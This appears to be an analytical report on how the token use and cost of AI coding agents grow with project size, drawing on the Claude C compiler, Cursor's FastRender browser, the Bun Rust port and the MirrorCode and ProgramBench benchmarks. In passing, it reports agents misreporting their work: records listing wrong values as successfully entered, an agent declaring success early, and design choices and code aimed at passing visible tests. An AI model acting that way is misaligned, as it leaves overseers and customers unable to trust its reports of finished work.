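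To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented histories containing a chosen share of errors. With a correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not fall this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

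Coding agents now generally use models that reason, but the evidence from newer models is mixed on whether reasoning protects a model from its earlier errors. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on coding problems, each preceded by a history of five wrong answers to the same problem. Accuracy fell by 36% on average. On geometry problems it fell by 37%, with a decline in all three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasoned before answering.

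The setting was harsher than most coding work because the history repeated a wrong answer without any sign that it was wrong, whereas a coding agent usually sees a test fail. The task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a simple counter going where the running total of Sinha and colleagues broke down, and attributes this to the counter's simpler step. Neither task measures how large the effect is when an agent builds software.

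A harness can prevent the harm that an agent's errors do through the context by clearing the history, but this doesn't repair errors in the files the agent has written. Sinha and colleagues found that clearing the history helped in their task, where the model needed only the current total. The Wisconsin workflow gave each subtask to an agent with a fresh context, partly to prevent the same harm.

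Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. The models continued 319 unfinished planning tasks in which another model had entered a wrong value. The researchers left the wrong value in place and changed only what was written about it in the history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished entries that the new model got right. These entries usually included the one with the wrong value.

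| History | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% |
| With a note describing the error and giving the correct value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the correct value had been entered | 44% |

The rewritten history made the results worse even though it showed the correct value, perhaps because it implied that the entry needed no more work. The note may have helped partly because it came from the user. Many runs reached their step limit, which could have affected the size of the differences. The study shows that recent models often fail to recover from an error that remains in the work, but it doesn't test self-conditioning directly because it has no comparison with a task that never contained an error.

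For software, the risk is that a compaction summary lists a feature as finished when the agent has written only part of it. This mistake would be easy to make, since in 393 of the 1,074 tasks that agents declared complete in the same study's source runs, the work contained a wrong value that the agent's own records listed as successfully entered.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long tasks fail because agents rarely notice and reverse an early mistake, and that agents make mistakes no more often on long tasks than on short ones. This conflicts with self-conditioning as a general explanation, but both accounts imply that a defect costs more to fix the longer it survives. If an agent finds a faulty data format after 500 lines, it can rewrite those lines. After 50,000 lines, hundreds of functions may depend on the format, and each is another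 place where the repair can go wrong. A small project ends before that much code can depend on a mistake, so extrapolating from its repair costs will probably underestimate those of a larger project, unless the larger project has tests that catch such mistakes early.

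## Three large builds compared: a compiler, a browser and a translated runtime

No public experiment appears to have tested scaling directly by giving the same agent, in the same harness, specifications for a 100,000-line program and a million-line program. The closest substitute is a pair of projects that companies chose to publish in early 2026: a C compiler of about 100,000 lines from Anthropic, and a web browser of more than a million lines from Cursor, a startup that sells coding tools. Later that year, agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. The translation was about as long as the browser, but the agents started from working source code.

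### The compiler

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler in Rust. A compiler is a program that turns source code into machine instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, which cost just under $20,000. The average session cost about $10 and produced about 50 lines of the finished program.

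A simple loop started a new session whenever one ended. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to pick another. No agent directed the others. The agents often made conflicting changes, but could usually resolve the conflicts themselves. A few agents had standing jobs, such as merging duplicate code or maintaining the documentation.

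This worked as long as there were hundreds of failing tests to choose from. It broke down when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because that was one large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have while presumably using many times the tokens. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the new compiler. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

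The finished compiler can build a working Linux system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generates for that stage is over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. Its assembler and linker are still unreliable, and its optimised output runs less efficiently than GCC's unoptimised output.

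Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems and largely failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. In the repair model described earlier, this happens when r, the number of new defects per repair, gets close to 1. The $20,000 is therefore the cost of a compiler that can build Linux with some help. It is only a lower bound on the cost of a full replacement for GCC, which Opus 4.6 might not have been able to finish at any price.

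The published accounts differ on how much people intervened. Carlini writes that the agents worked without active human intervention, while Zhao and colleagues, who tested the compiler for SpecBench, describe "continuous human supervision." The disagreement may be mostly about wording. Carlini left the code to the agents but put most of his effort into the tests and feedback they worked from. When he saw them make mistakes, he designed new tests to catch those mistakes. When the agents began to break existing features near the end, he added automatic checks to block such changes. The $20,000 doesn't include his time, and a smaller project might have needed much less of it.

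Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he compares the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might build. The classic compiler structure was in place from the first major commit. He found nothing novel in the design, and he thinks some choices were aimed at passing tests, so the compiler is unlikely to work well far beyond its test suite.

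Lattner's review also gives reason for caution in using the compiler's cost to estimate the cost of other software. Compilers have a standard design, clear measures of success and decades of public source code, and he believes Claude learned from LLVM and GCC in training. A 100,000-line program without such precedents could take many more tokens.

### The browser

Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on Cursor's browser, FastRender, for close to a week and wrote over a million lines in 1,000 files. In an interview with the software developer Simon Willison, Lin said the number of agents peaked at about 2,000 (Willison 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

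Most of the difficulty was in coordinating the agents. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, describes the arrangements Cursor tried before finding one that could run for a week.

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track of the work and declared success early |
| Several agents, started by hand from a map of the tasks | They got through more work, but could not communicate |
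| Equal agents sharing a task file with locks | Twenty agents did the work of one to three |
| The same, without locks | Overhead fell, but agents avoided difficult tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up each round |
| One lead agent that also planned | It had too many jobs, and sometimes stopped starting workers |
| A tree of planners, with separate workers | It ran for a week |

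In the final arrangement, one planner is responsible for the whole project and can hand parts of it to subplanners, which can divide them again. A worker takes one task, completes it on its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. Workers never communicate with each other.

This largely avoids the growth in communication that Brooks warned about. If every pair of 2,000 agents had to coordinate, there would be 1,999,000 pairs, whereas a tree connecting them has only 1,999 links. Agents can still make conflicting changes to the same code, but Lin reports that most changes didn't conflict because the planners gave workers separate parts of the browser. He had also tried an "integrator" agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but removed it because it became a bottleneck.

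Cursor also let the agents save code with small errors. When it had required every change to be perfect, a single typing mistake could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another. Lin says errors appeared and disappeared at a steady rate under the looser rule. He adds that a release would still need a final round of repairs, which a buyer would also have to pay for.

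Nobody steered the agents during a run, but people changed the instructions and the harness between runs. The first simple version of the browser had a design that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the initial specification. In a later run, the agents reorganised the code into many separate packages. The week-long run therefore followed attempts whose cost Cursor hasn't reported separately.

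### What Cursor's browser could do

Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" (Fortune, 2026). Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, by the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026), found that the browser didn't compile. The attempt produced 34 errors, and none of the previous 100 commits compiled cleanly either.

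The post also suggested that the browser had never compiled, which was probably wrong. Willison tried the browser, and about a week after the criticism he watched Lin load pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, which were usable but slow. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building that part. The compile errors are consistent with Cursor's decision to tolerate errors, but they also show that Cursor had published the code without the final round of repairs.

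Truell's claim to have built the browser's rendering engine "from-scratch" was also misleading. A forum comment by nindalf quotes him listing HTML parsing and a custom JavaScript engine among its parts, but points out that the project used existing libraries to parse HTML and CSS and to run JavaScript. The comment calls the browser Servo, an older open-source browser engine, "with extra steps." That goes further than the evidence, since parsing is only one part of a browser.

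Lin agreed that the agents had borrowed components they should perhaps have written themselves, including Taffy, which arranges some page layouts. He had never told them which libraries to avoid. The agents had also built a JavaScript engine, but one agent added an existing engine, QuickJS, so that it could continue without waiting for the others.

Borrowed code can raise or lower the number of tokens per line. A library that stays outside the codebase provides features without adding lines. But the agents copied Taffy into the project and modified it, so a line count may include code they didn't write.

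Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the company sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The company sells the tool that produced the scores. It describes the architecture as tightly coupled, and tokens per line should keep rising as a tightly coupled program grows. Extending this browser could therefore cost more per line than starting it did.

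### An exponent from two projects

The compiler took 2.14 billion tokens for 100,000 lines, or about 21,000 tokens per line. Lin gives the browser's use only as "trillions of tokens." A single trillion would come to a million tokens for each of a million lines, 47 times as many as for the compiler. Taking the two projects as points on a power law gives

exponent = log(1,000 billion / 2.14 billion) / log(1,000,000 / 100,000) = 2.7

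This would mean a program ten times longer takes 467 times as many tokens. The same curve gives implausible results for small programs. It predicts 4.6 million tokens for 10,000 lines but only 9,800 for 1,000 lines. That is about ten tokens per line, roughly enough for the code itself, with nothing left for instructions, reading or testing. An exponent of 2.7 can't hold all the way from small programs to million-line ones, and there is little reason to trust it between 100,000 lines and a million either.

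The line counts are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues count 186,000 lines in the compiler, not 100,000. They don't say how they counted, and Carlini planned to let Claude keep changing the compiler after he published his account, so the two counts may describe different versions. If the $20,000 version had 186,000 lines, the browser is only 5.4 times as long as the compiler and the exponent rises to 3.7.

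Line counts for the browser vary even more. Lin reports over a million lines, while Software Improvement Group found over 3 million, which agrees with Truell's claim. Willison (2026) puts it at about 1.6 million lines of Rust. With 3 million lines for the browser and 100,000 for the compiler, the exponent falls to 1.8.

Cursor's token total may also include work on projects other than the browser. Lin writes that the agents used the tokens "toward a single goal," which suggests the browser alone. But his post also describes other projects, and The Decoder lists three that were still running: a Java language server with 550,000 lines, a Windows 7 emulator with 1.2 million and a copy of Excel with 1.6 million. If the tokens were divided among these three and the browser in proportion to their length, the browser's share would be less than a quarter.

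A screenshot in Willison's interview allows a rough check. It shows a later run that worked on how the browser handles CSS, the language that sets how web pages look. After 46 hours, the harness's counters, which seem to show input and output tokens, stood at 12.9 billion and 0.5 billion. At that rate, the run would use about 49 billion tokens in a week. Lin said each machine ran about 300 agents, so a peak of 2,000 agents would have needed about seven machines. Seven such runs would use about 340 billion tokens in a week.

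The run in the screenshot had only about 120 planners and workers active. Scaling by the number of agents instead gives roughly 820 billion tokens for 2,000 agents over a week. Both estimates assume that the later run was typical and that the peak lasted all week. On these estimates, the browser's main run may have used less than a trillion tokens, and "trillions" would then include earlier runs or other projects.

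### Cache reads and the missing tokens

The most important problem may be that the two totals include different tokens. The compiler's reported tokens would cost $13,500 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the prices used earlier for later Opus models, even if every input token were billed at full price. The actual bill was almost $20,000. The most likely explanation is that the 2 billion input tokens don't include cache reads.

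If the remaining $6,500 paid for cache reads at $0.50 per million, there were about 13 billion of them. If the reported input was all cache writes, which cost $6.25 per million, about $4,000 remains, enough for 8 billion cache reads. Either way, the compiler's true total would be 10 to 15 billion tokens, or 100,000 to 150,000 per line. (Higher rates for very long prompts could account for part of the difference.)

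The browser's token total probably includes re-sent history. Lin reports 10 million tool calls over the week, so a trillion tokens would be 100,000 per call. That is a normal amount if the count includes the whole prompt each time, but far too much if it includes only new text. This is only a rough check, because an agent can make several tool calls in one turn.

The table shows how the exponent changes with these choices. The first row uses 100,000 lines and 2.14 billion tokens for the compiler, and a million lines and a trillion tokens for the browser. Each later row changes only the quantities listed in it.

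| Assumptions | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Reported figures, with one trillion tokens for the browser | 2.7 |
| 186,000 lines for the compiler | 3.7 |
| 186,000 lines for the compiler, 2 trillion tokens for the browser | 4.1 |
| 3 million lines for the browser | 1.8 |
| 340 billion tokens for the browser | 2.2 |
| 10 billion tokens for the compiler | 2.0 |
| 10 billion tokens for the compiler, 3 million lines for the browser | 1.4 |
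| The same, with 340 billion tokens for the browser | 1.0 |

An exponent of 4.1 would mean that a program ten times larger takes more than 10,000 times as many tokens. The low values are more plausible because they are based on counting both projects' tokens the same way, but the last row also depends on a favourable line count and a guess from one screenshot.

The exponent for money would probably be lower than the exponent for tokens, though Cursor has not published the browser's cost. At the Pegatron developer's average price of $0.57 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $570,000, about 28 times as much as the compiler. That gives an exponent of 1.5 for money, compared with 2.7 for the reported tokens. The $570,000 is only an illustration, because Cursor mainly used GPT-5.2, which has different prices, and its share of cache reads may also have been different.

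Even exact totals would not isolate the effect of size, because the projects used different models, harnesses and specifications and stopped at different levels of quality. The compiler could build many real programs, while the browser had no working JavaScript. If a larger project stops at an earlier stage, its recorded cost is less than the cost of completing it, so correcting for quality would raise the exponent.

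The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much browser the customer wanted. After criticising Cursor, embedding-shapes built a different browser with a single Codex agent in three days. Willison reports that it had 20,000 lines of Rust, used no Rust libraries and displayed his website. It presumably supports much less of the web than FastRender does, and a person directed the agent. Still, two attempts to build a browser produced programs that differed in length by a factor of 50 or more. Measuring the request by the length of the finished code would count any unnecessary code in FastRender as something the customer asked for.

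### The Bun port

The cost of Bun's move from the language Zig to Rust is better documented, although the project was a translation, not a new program. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs its developers, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. About 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 11 days and wrote more than a million lines, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. Sumner estimated the job would have taken a human team about a year.

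Before the new code replaced the old, the agents used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 690 million output tokens and 72 billion cache reads. Willison (2026) gives the price as about $165,000. The counts reproduce that bill if input cost $10 per million tokens, output $50 and cache reads $1:

$59,000 + $34,500 + $72,000 = $165,500

| | Compiler | Browser | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | 16 | About 2,000 at the peak | About 64 |
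| Time | 2 weeks | About 1 week | 11 days |
| Lines written | 100,000 | Over 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Reported tokens | 2.1 billion | "Trillions" | 78.6 billion |
| Reported tokens per line | 21,000 | 1 million or more | 79,000 |
| Cost | $20,000 | Not published | $165,000 |

The Bun port has about ten times as many lines as the compiler and cost about eight times as much, which gives an exponent of 0.9. The prices inferred for Fable 5 are twice those used for the compiler. At the compiler's prices, the port would have cost about $83,000, and the exponent would be 0.6. If we count the 535,496 original lines instead of the new ones, the port is 5.4 times as large as the compiler, and the exponent based on the actual bills is 1.3.

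Pairing the compiler with the browser therefore gives a token exponent of 2.7, while pairing it with Bun gives a cost exponent below 1. The browser and the Bun port are similar in reported length, but if the browser used a trillion tokens, it used about 13 times as many as the port. This suggests that the type of work can matter more than a tenfold change in length.

As with the ReCodeAgent translations, the existing source code determined the design. An agent translating one piece could compare its translation with the original and didn't have to work out what the rest of the program needed.

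The agents could also run the same tests on both versions, because the tests did not depend on the programming language. The tests contained a million assertions, or individual checks (Willison, 2026). Other agents reviewed the code and tried to find faults in it. When something went wrong, the developers changed the process that generated the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

These advantages took years of work to create. Sumner had written Bun's first line of Zig in April 2021, about five years earlier. The $165,000 covers none of the work on the original program or its tests, and someone who wants a new million-line program would start without either.

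The port still needed people. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's commits, identifies 88 from Sumner's own computer, including decisions on architecture and the final merge. It also shows that the agents committed most of their work without compiling it first. The typical gap between commits was nine seconds, but compiling the Rust code took minutes. As with Cursor's browser, the agents wrote code quickly and left many errors for later.

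devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported that by 9 May, after six days, a version of 960,000 lines passed 99.8% of the tests. Sumner said at the time that there was a very high chance he would throw the code away. If the six days and the later total of 11 days both start from the beginning, the remaining tests and other preparations took five days, almost as long as reaching 99.8%.

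The port has the best evidence of working in practice. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code since 17 June, and Willison (2026) found a version number in his own copy that supports this. Sumner reports that few users noticed the change. Anthropic used its own model and developers on a program it owned, so an outside customer might not get the same result for $165,000.

### Whether parallel work uses more tokens

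All three projects ran many agents at once, and adding agents can increase token use even if the program stays the same. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 354 programming tasks, using GPT-5.4 in Codex, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Kimi K3 in Kimi Code. Each harness attempted every task twice with the same model, prompt and time limit, once with the main agent free to start sub-agents and once with it working alone.

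Across all tasks, runs with sub-agents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as runs without them, depending on the harness. The next table breaks this down by benchmark. The first row covers single repairs to existing code, and the other rows are in order of average program or change size. The ratios are calculated from the average tokens per task that Li and colleagues report. The last column shows the change in the share of tests passed, averaged over the three harnesses.

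| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | Change in tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.5 times | 2.1 times | 1.0 times | −9.3 points |
| RepoZero | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.6 times | −8.3 points |
| NL2Repo | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 0.0 points |
| ProgramBench | 2.9 times | 1.0 times | 1.9 times | +1.2 points |
| LoopsBench | 4.5 times | 1.4 times | 3.7 times | +4.3 points |

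Sub-agents were more useful on larger tasks, but for Codex and Kimi Code they increased token use by a larger proportion. From RepoZero to LoopsBench, the ratio of tokens used with sub-agents to tokens used without them rose from 2.8 to 4.5 for Codex and from 1.6 to 3.7 for Kimi Code, while Claude Code showed no such rise. If the two rises occurred over a single tenfold increase in task size, they would add 0.2 and 0.4 to the scaling exponent, respectively, and less if the size increase was larger.

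The benchmarks differ in task as well as size. In RepoZero, agents rebuild packages in another language, while in LoopsBench they make a series of dependent changes to a codebase. On ProgramBench, runs by Claude Code and Kimi Code lasted about 40 minutes in both modes, which seems to have been the time limit. Their token totals therefore probably leave out tokens they would have used without the limit, and the ratios could have been different if the agents had continued.

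Part of the extra use comes from each sub-agent having to learn about the code it will change. Coordination failures, such as agents overwriting each other's files or starting more sub-agents than the time limit allowed, add to it. Reviewers found at least one such failure in 650 of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents. In one run, Kimi Code gave 22 commands of a biology program to 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish. It ran out of time before it could combine their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

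Parallel work did not usually save time either. The average run took longer with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of harness and benchmark. Codex used 24 million tokens per solved task with sub-agents and under 8 million without them, counting failed runs in both totals. But among tasks that a harness solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents was at least 20% faster in about one case in eight.

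The measured increases are too small to account for the reported gap between the compiler and the browser. Dividing the browser's trillion tokens by 4.5, the largest ratio in the table, would still leave it with about ten times as many tokens per line as reported for the compiler. Even that overcorrects, because a team of agents also built the compiler. The effect could be larger with 2,000 agents, since Li and colleagues observed only runs with far fewer. The highest average peak was 37 sub-agents at once, for Kimi Code on hard LoopsBench tasks.

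Cursor claims that its system uses computing power "in proportion to the task's complexity," which would suggest an exponent of about 1 if complexity grew in proportion to length. It gives no measure of complexity, so outsiders can't check this. Lin also reports "linear scaling of token throughput," but this describes how much faster the system uses tokens as agents are added. To show that a larger browser doesn't cost more per line, Cursor would also have to report how much working code those tokens produced at different sizes.

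## What benchmarks show across project sizes

The compiler, the browser and the Bun port differed in size, model, harness and standard of completeness. A benchmark, a set of tasks with fixed rules and scoring, can remove most of the differences other than size because the same agent attempts small and large programs under the same conditions. Larger programs may still be harder for reasons other than size, and limits on time or money may end the most expensive runs before they finish.

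### MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released the MirrorCode benchmark with METR in June 2026. It is meant to test how large a software project AI can complete on its own, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An agent has to rebuild one of 25 existing command-line programs without seeing the source code. The programs include small Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

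The agent gets the documentation, a set of example tests and a copy of the original program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, but it can call a tool that runs its code against the example tests. The harness compacts the history when it no longer fits in the context window. After the agent submits its program, Epoch AI moves the code to a separate environment without the original and runs the full set of hundreds or thousands of tests, of which an average of 34% are held out from the agent. A task counts as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test.

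The harness and scoring rule are the same for every program, but the budget varies. In the first evaluation, Epoch AI limited each attempt to 1 billion tokens, except on the largest programs, and set no time limit. Its leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. At the Pegatron developer's average price per token, 10 billion tokens would cost $5,700. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* notes that many coding benchmarks limit spending to $1 to $10.

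In the first results, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI sorts the programs into Small, Medium and Large. All the models reliably rebuilt Small programs such as `uuid`, but none solved a Large one. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests.

An overall score like Opus 4.7's 56% depends on how many small programs the benchmark includes. Ten of the 25 are Small. If every program counts equally, 56% is equivalent to solving 14 programs every time. If Opus 4.7 always solved the ten Small ones, it succeeded only 27% of the time on the other 15. Gemini's 32% is equivalent to solving eight programs, so it can't have solved every Small one reliably. The leaderboard leaves out the Small programs, so the same model would probably score lower there despite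 the larger budget. Epoch AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

These results also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Stronger models than Opus 4.7 have come out since June, and they may well solve programs that no model solved in the first evaluation.

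Even the first models may have come close on some large programs. The benchmark's paper, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) in his newsletter *Import AI 466*, reports that at least one run passed every test for 17 of the 25 programs, and that the best run passed more than 99% for four others. Opus 4.7 "reimplemented" `pkl`, an Apple configuration language whose code runs to 61,000 lines. This seems to conflict with The Decoder's report that no model solved a Large program, but both can be right if `pkl` is in the Medium group or if Opus 4.7's version narrowly missed a perfect score.

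The line counts are a doubtful measure of how much the agent had to build. Clark gives 87,000 lines for `qsv_select`, which selects and reorders the columns of a table. That number presumably covers the whole `qsv` toolkit, since selecting columns should take a small fraction of that code. A program's line count can include code that the agent never needs to reproduce, as with the coreutils programs in the Wisconsin study.

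Subject matter also affects difficulty. The models struggled most with `ruff`, which checks and formats Python code, and also had particular trouble with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

Requiring every test to pass can make success rates fall as projects grow, even if the quality of the code stays the same. Suppose an agent's program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It has an 82% chance of passing all the tests if there are 200, but only a 14% chance if there are 2,000. The decline is partly real, because a larger program has more behaviour to get right. But a customer who would accept a few minor faults should expect a higher chance of success than this rule implies, and a smaller decline with size.

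### The cost of `gotree` and of a 19-day run

`gotree`, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees, has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, or about $16 per 1,000 lines of the original. The best version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The failed test covered an unusual case of a rarely used command for changing date annotations. The task therefore still counts as unsolved under the benchmark's rule, though most customers would probably consider the program finished.

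Clark quotes costs of $100 to $400 for versions of `gotree` that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote in several programming languages. Because of this fourfold range, comparing a single `gotree` run with a single run on a program ten times larger could give scaling exponents 0.6 apart, depending on which `gotree` run is used.

Epoch AI also mentions an attempt at one of the largest tasks that ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, ten times the cost of `gotree`. The two runs give no usable exponent, because Epoch AI's page doesn't name the program or model used in the 19-day attempt, or give the program's size or the outcome. If the same model succeeded on a program of 160,000 lines, the exponent would be 1.0, and if the program had 40,000 lines, it would be 2.6. If the attempt failed, both values would be too low.

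These results suggest that time and money can grow at different rates. The long attempt took 33 times as long as `gotree` and cost ten times as much, or about $6 an hour compared with $18 for `gotree`. Slow tests or a cheaper model could explain the lower hourly cost.

### Differences between models, and memorized code

The choice of model can change cost as much as a large change in project size. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same MirrorCode tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1. When projects differ tenfold in size, a threefold cost difference between models changes the apparent scaling exponent by 0.48. A company that switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 between its small and large projects would overestimate how fast cost grows with size, and one that switched from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 would underestimate it. Because costs moved in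 opposite directions in the two model families, no standard correction for newer models would work.

The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen much of their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorized them. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorization and failed on some that did. This is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain most of the results, but Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

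Memorization could also distort the effect of size. If the larger programs tend to be better known, memorization may have helped models more with those programs, and cost would then grow faster for original software than for these reconstructions. Epoch AI has agents write each program in more than one language, including less common ones such as Ada, which makes it harder to copy remembered code, but a model could still reuse a remembered design.

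### How unfinished runs distort costs

When an agent runs out of budget before finishing a project, the full cost is higher than the recorded cost by an unknown amount. Leaving out such runs, or treating their recorded costs as complete, makes large projects look cheaper than they are.

Suppose every run of a small project finishes for $200. A project ten times larger would cost $1,000 to finish in half of its runs and $5,000 in the other half, but a spending cap stops any run that reaches $1,500. Ten runs of the larger project then produce five finished programs at $1,000 each and five unfinished ones at $1,500 each.

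| Measure of the larger project's cost | Amount | Multiple of the small project | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of finished runs | $1,000 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Average of all runs | $1,250 | 6.25 | 0.80 |
| Total spending per finished program | $2,500 | 12.5 | 1.10 |
| Average cost without a cap | $3,000 | 15 | 1.18 |

The two simple averages make larger projects look cheaper per line, although in this example they are more expensive. Total spending per finished program comes closer to the true cost. It is useful to a customer who can keep retrying until a run is cheap, which works only if the runs differ by luck. If half of all projects of that size always cost $5,000, a customer with one of those projects could pay the $1,500 repeatedly without getting a program.

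A spending cap can also make costs look flat. If every run on a third project, ten times larger again, reached the $1,500 cap, the recorded cost per run would be only 20% more than the second project's $1,250, no matter how much it would have cost to finish.

Something similar happened when Li and colleagues compared agents with and without sub-agents, giving each run about 40 minutes. The table shows averages for the runs without sub-agents on NL2Repo, where agents build a program from a written description, and on ProgramBench, where the programs are typically larger.

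| Agent | Tokens, NL2Repo | Tokens, ProgramBench | Minutes, NL2Repo | Minutes, ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.9 million | 9.2 million | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Code | 6.5 million | 6.2 million | 34 | 39 |
| Kimi Code | 2.2 million | 6.1 million | 18 | 40 |

Codex usually stopped well before the deadline and used about three times as many tokens on ProgramBench as on NL2Repo. Claude Code used slightly fewer on ProgramBench, but it solved none of the tasks there and passed only 1.8% of the tests on average, whereas it solved 58% of the NL2Repo tasks. Its 6.2 million tokens mostly reflect how much it could use in 40 minutes, so they aren't good evidence that larger programs cost no more.

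The seven-day limit on MirrorCode's leaderboard could have the same effect. If the limit had stopped the 19-day attempt and the agent had spent money at a steady rate, the recorded cost would have been about $960 instead of $2,600.

### Why ProgramBench scores were so much lower

ProgramBench and MirrorCode set similar tasks, but their first results were very different.

| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench |
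|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Tests the agent can run | About 66% on average | None |
| Limits in the first evaluation | 1 billion tokens for Small and Medium programs, no time limit | 1,000 steps and 6 hours |
| Opus 4.7's spending | $251 on `gotree` | $3.81 on average |
| Programs with a perfect run | 17 | 0 |
| Nearly perfect results | Over 99% of tests on 4 more programs | At least 95% of tests on 3% of programs (Opus 4.7) |

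Size does not explain this. ProgramBench includes huge programs such as FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, but its median original program has 8,635 lines, about half as many as `gotree`, and agents failed on the small ones too. Complexity seems to matter within ProgramBench. Yang and colleagues found that agents consistently scored higher on simple tools such as `fzf` and `gron`, and that the order of difficulty was roughly the same across models.

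Strict scoring doesn't explain it either. Both benchmarks require a program to pass every test, but lowering the threshold to 95% of tests would have credited Opus 4.7 with only six of ProgramBench's 200 programs.

Unfair tests are a more serious possibility. An agent wrote ProgramBench's tests with access to the original source code, so some could have checked behaviour that nobody could reasonably discover without it. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation. In five tasks, the output could plausibly have depended on details of the implementation, but no test checked those details. The audit is reassuring, although Yang and colleagues also made the benchmark.

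Even a fair test can be hard to prepare for, because the agent has to work out which of the program's many behaviours matter. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) split the work between two agents: one explored the original program and wrote a specification, and the other used it to write the code. Across four models, this improved the share of ProgramBench tests passed by between 6.9% and 21.3%.

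One example is `gomplate`, a tool that fills in text templates and has a large library of built-in functions. GPT-5.5 listed all the groups of functions on its fourth turn. It never mentioned six of them again in the remaining 25 turns and left them out of its program, which failed 126 tests as a result. A larger specification gives an agent more to lose track of, so this kind of failure probably becomes more common as projects grow.

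A better specification still did not produce many complete programs. The difference in spending is far larger, with Opus 4.7 spending 66 times as much on `gotree` as on the average ProgramBench task. ProgramBench's limits did not force it to stop so early, since it averaged 93 of the 1,000 model calls allowed. Higher spending did not guarantee better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27.09 per task, seven times as much as Opus 4.7, and passed 95% of the tests on only 1.6% of programs.

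The best explanation is probably feedback from tests. MirrorCode agents can run the example tests and keep working while some fail, whereas ProgramBench agents have to come up with their own checks and can easily stop too soon. Giving ProgramBench agents some of the hidden tests would show how much this feedback matters. SpecBench showed that agents can pass visible tests without building a program that works as a whole, but MirrorCode guards against this with held-out tests.

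If this explanation is right, the $3.81 is roughly what it cost to run Opus 4.7 until it treated the program as finished, and the cost of a complete program is unknown. Without good tests, a customer could likewise underestimate the cost of completing a small project.

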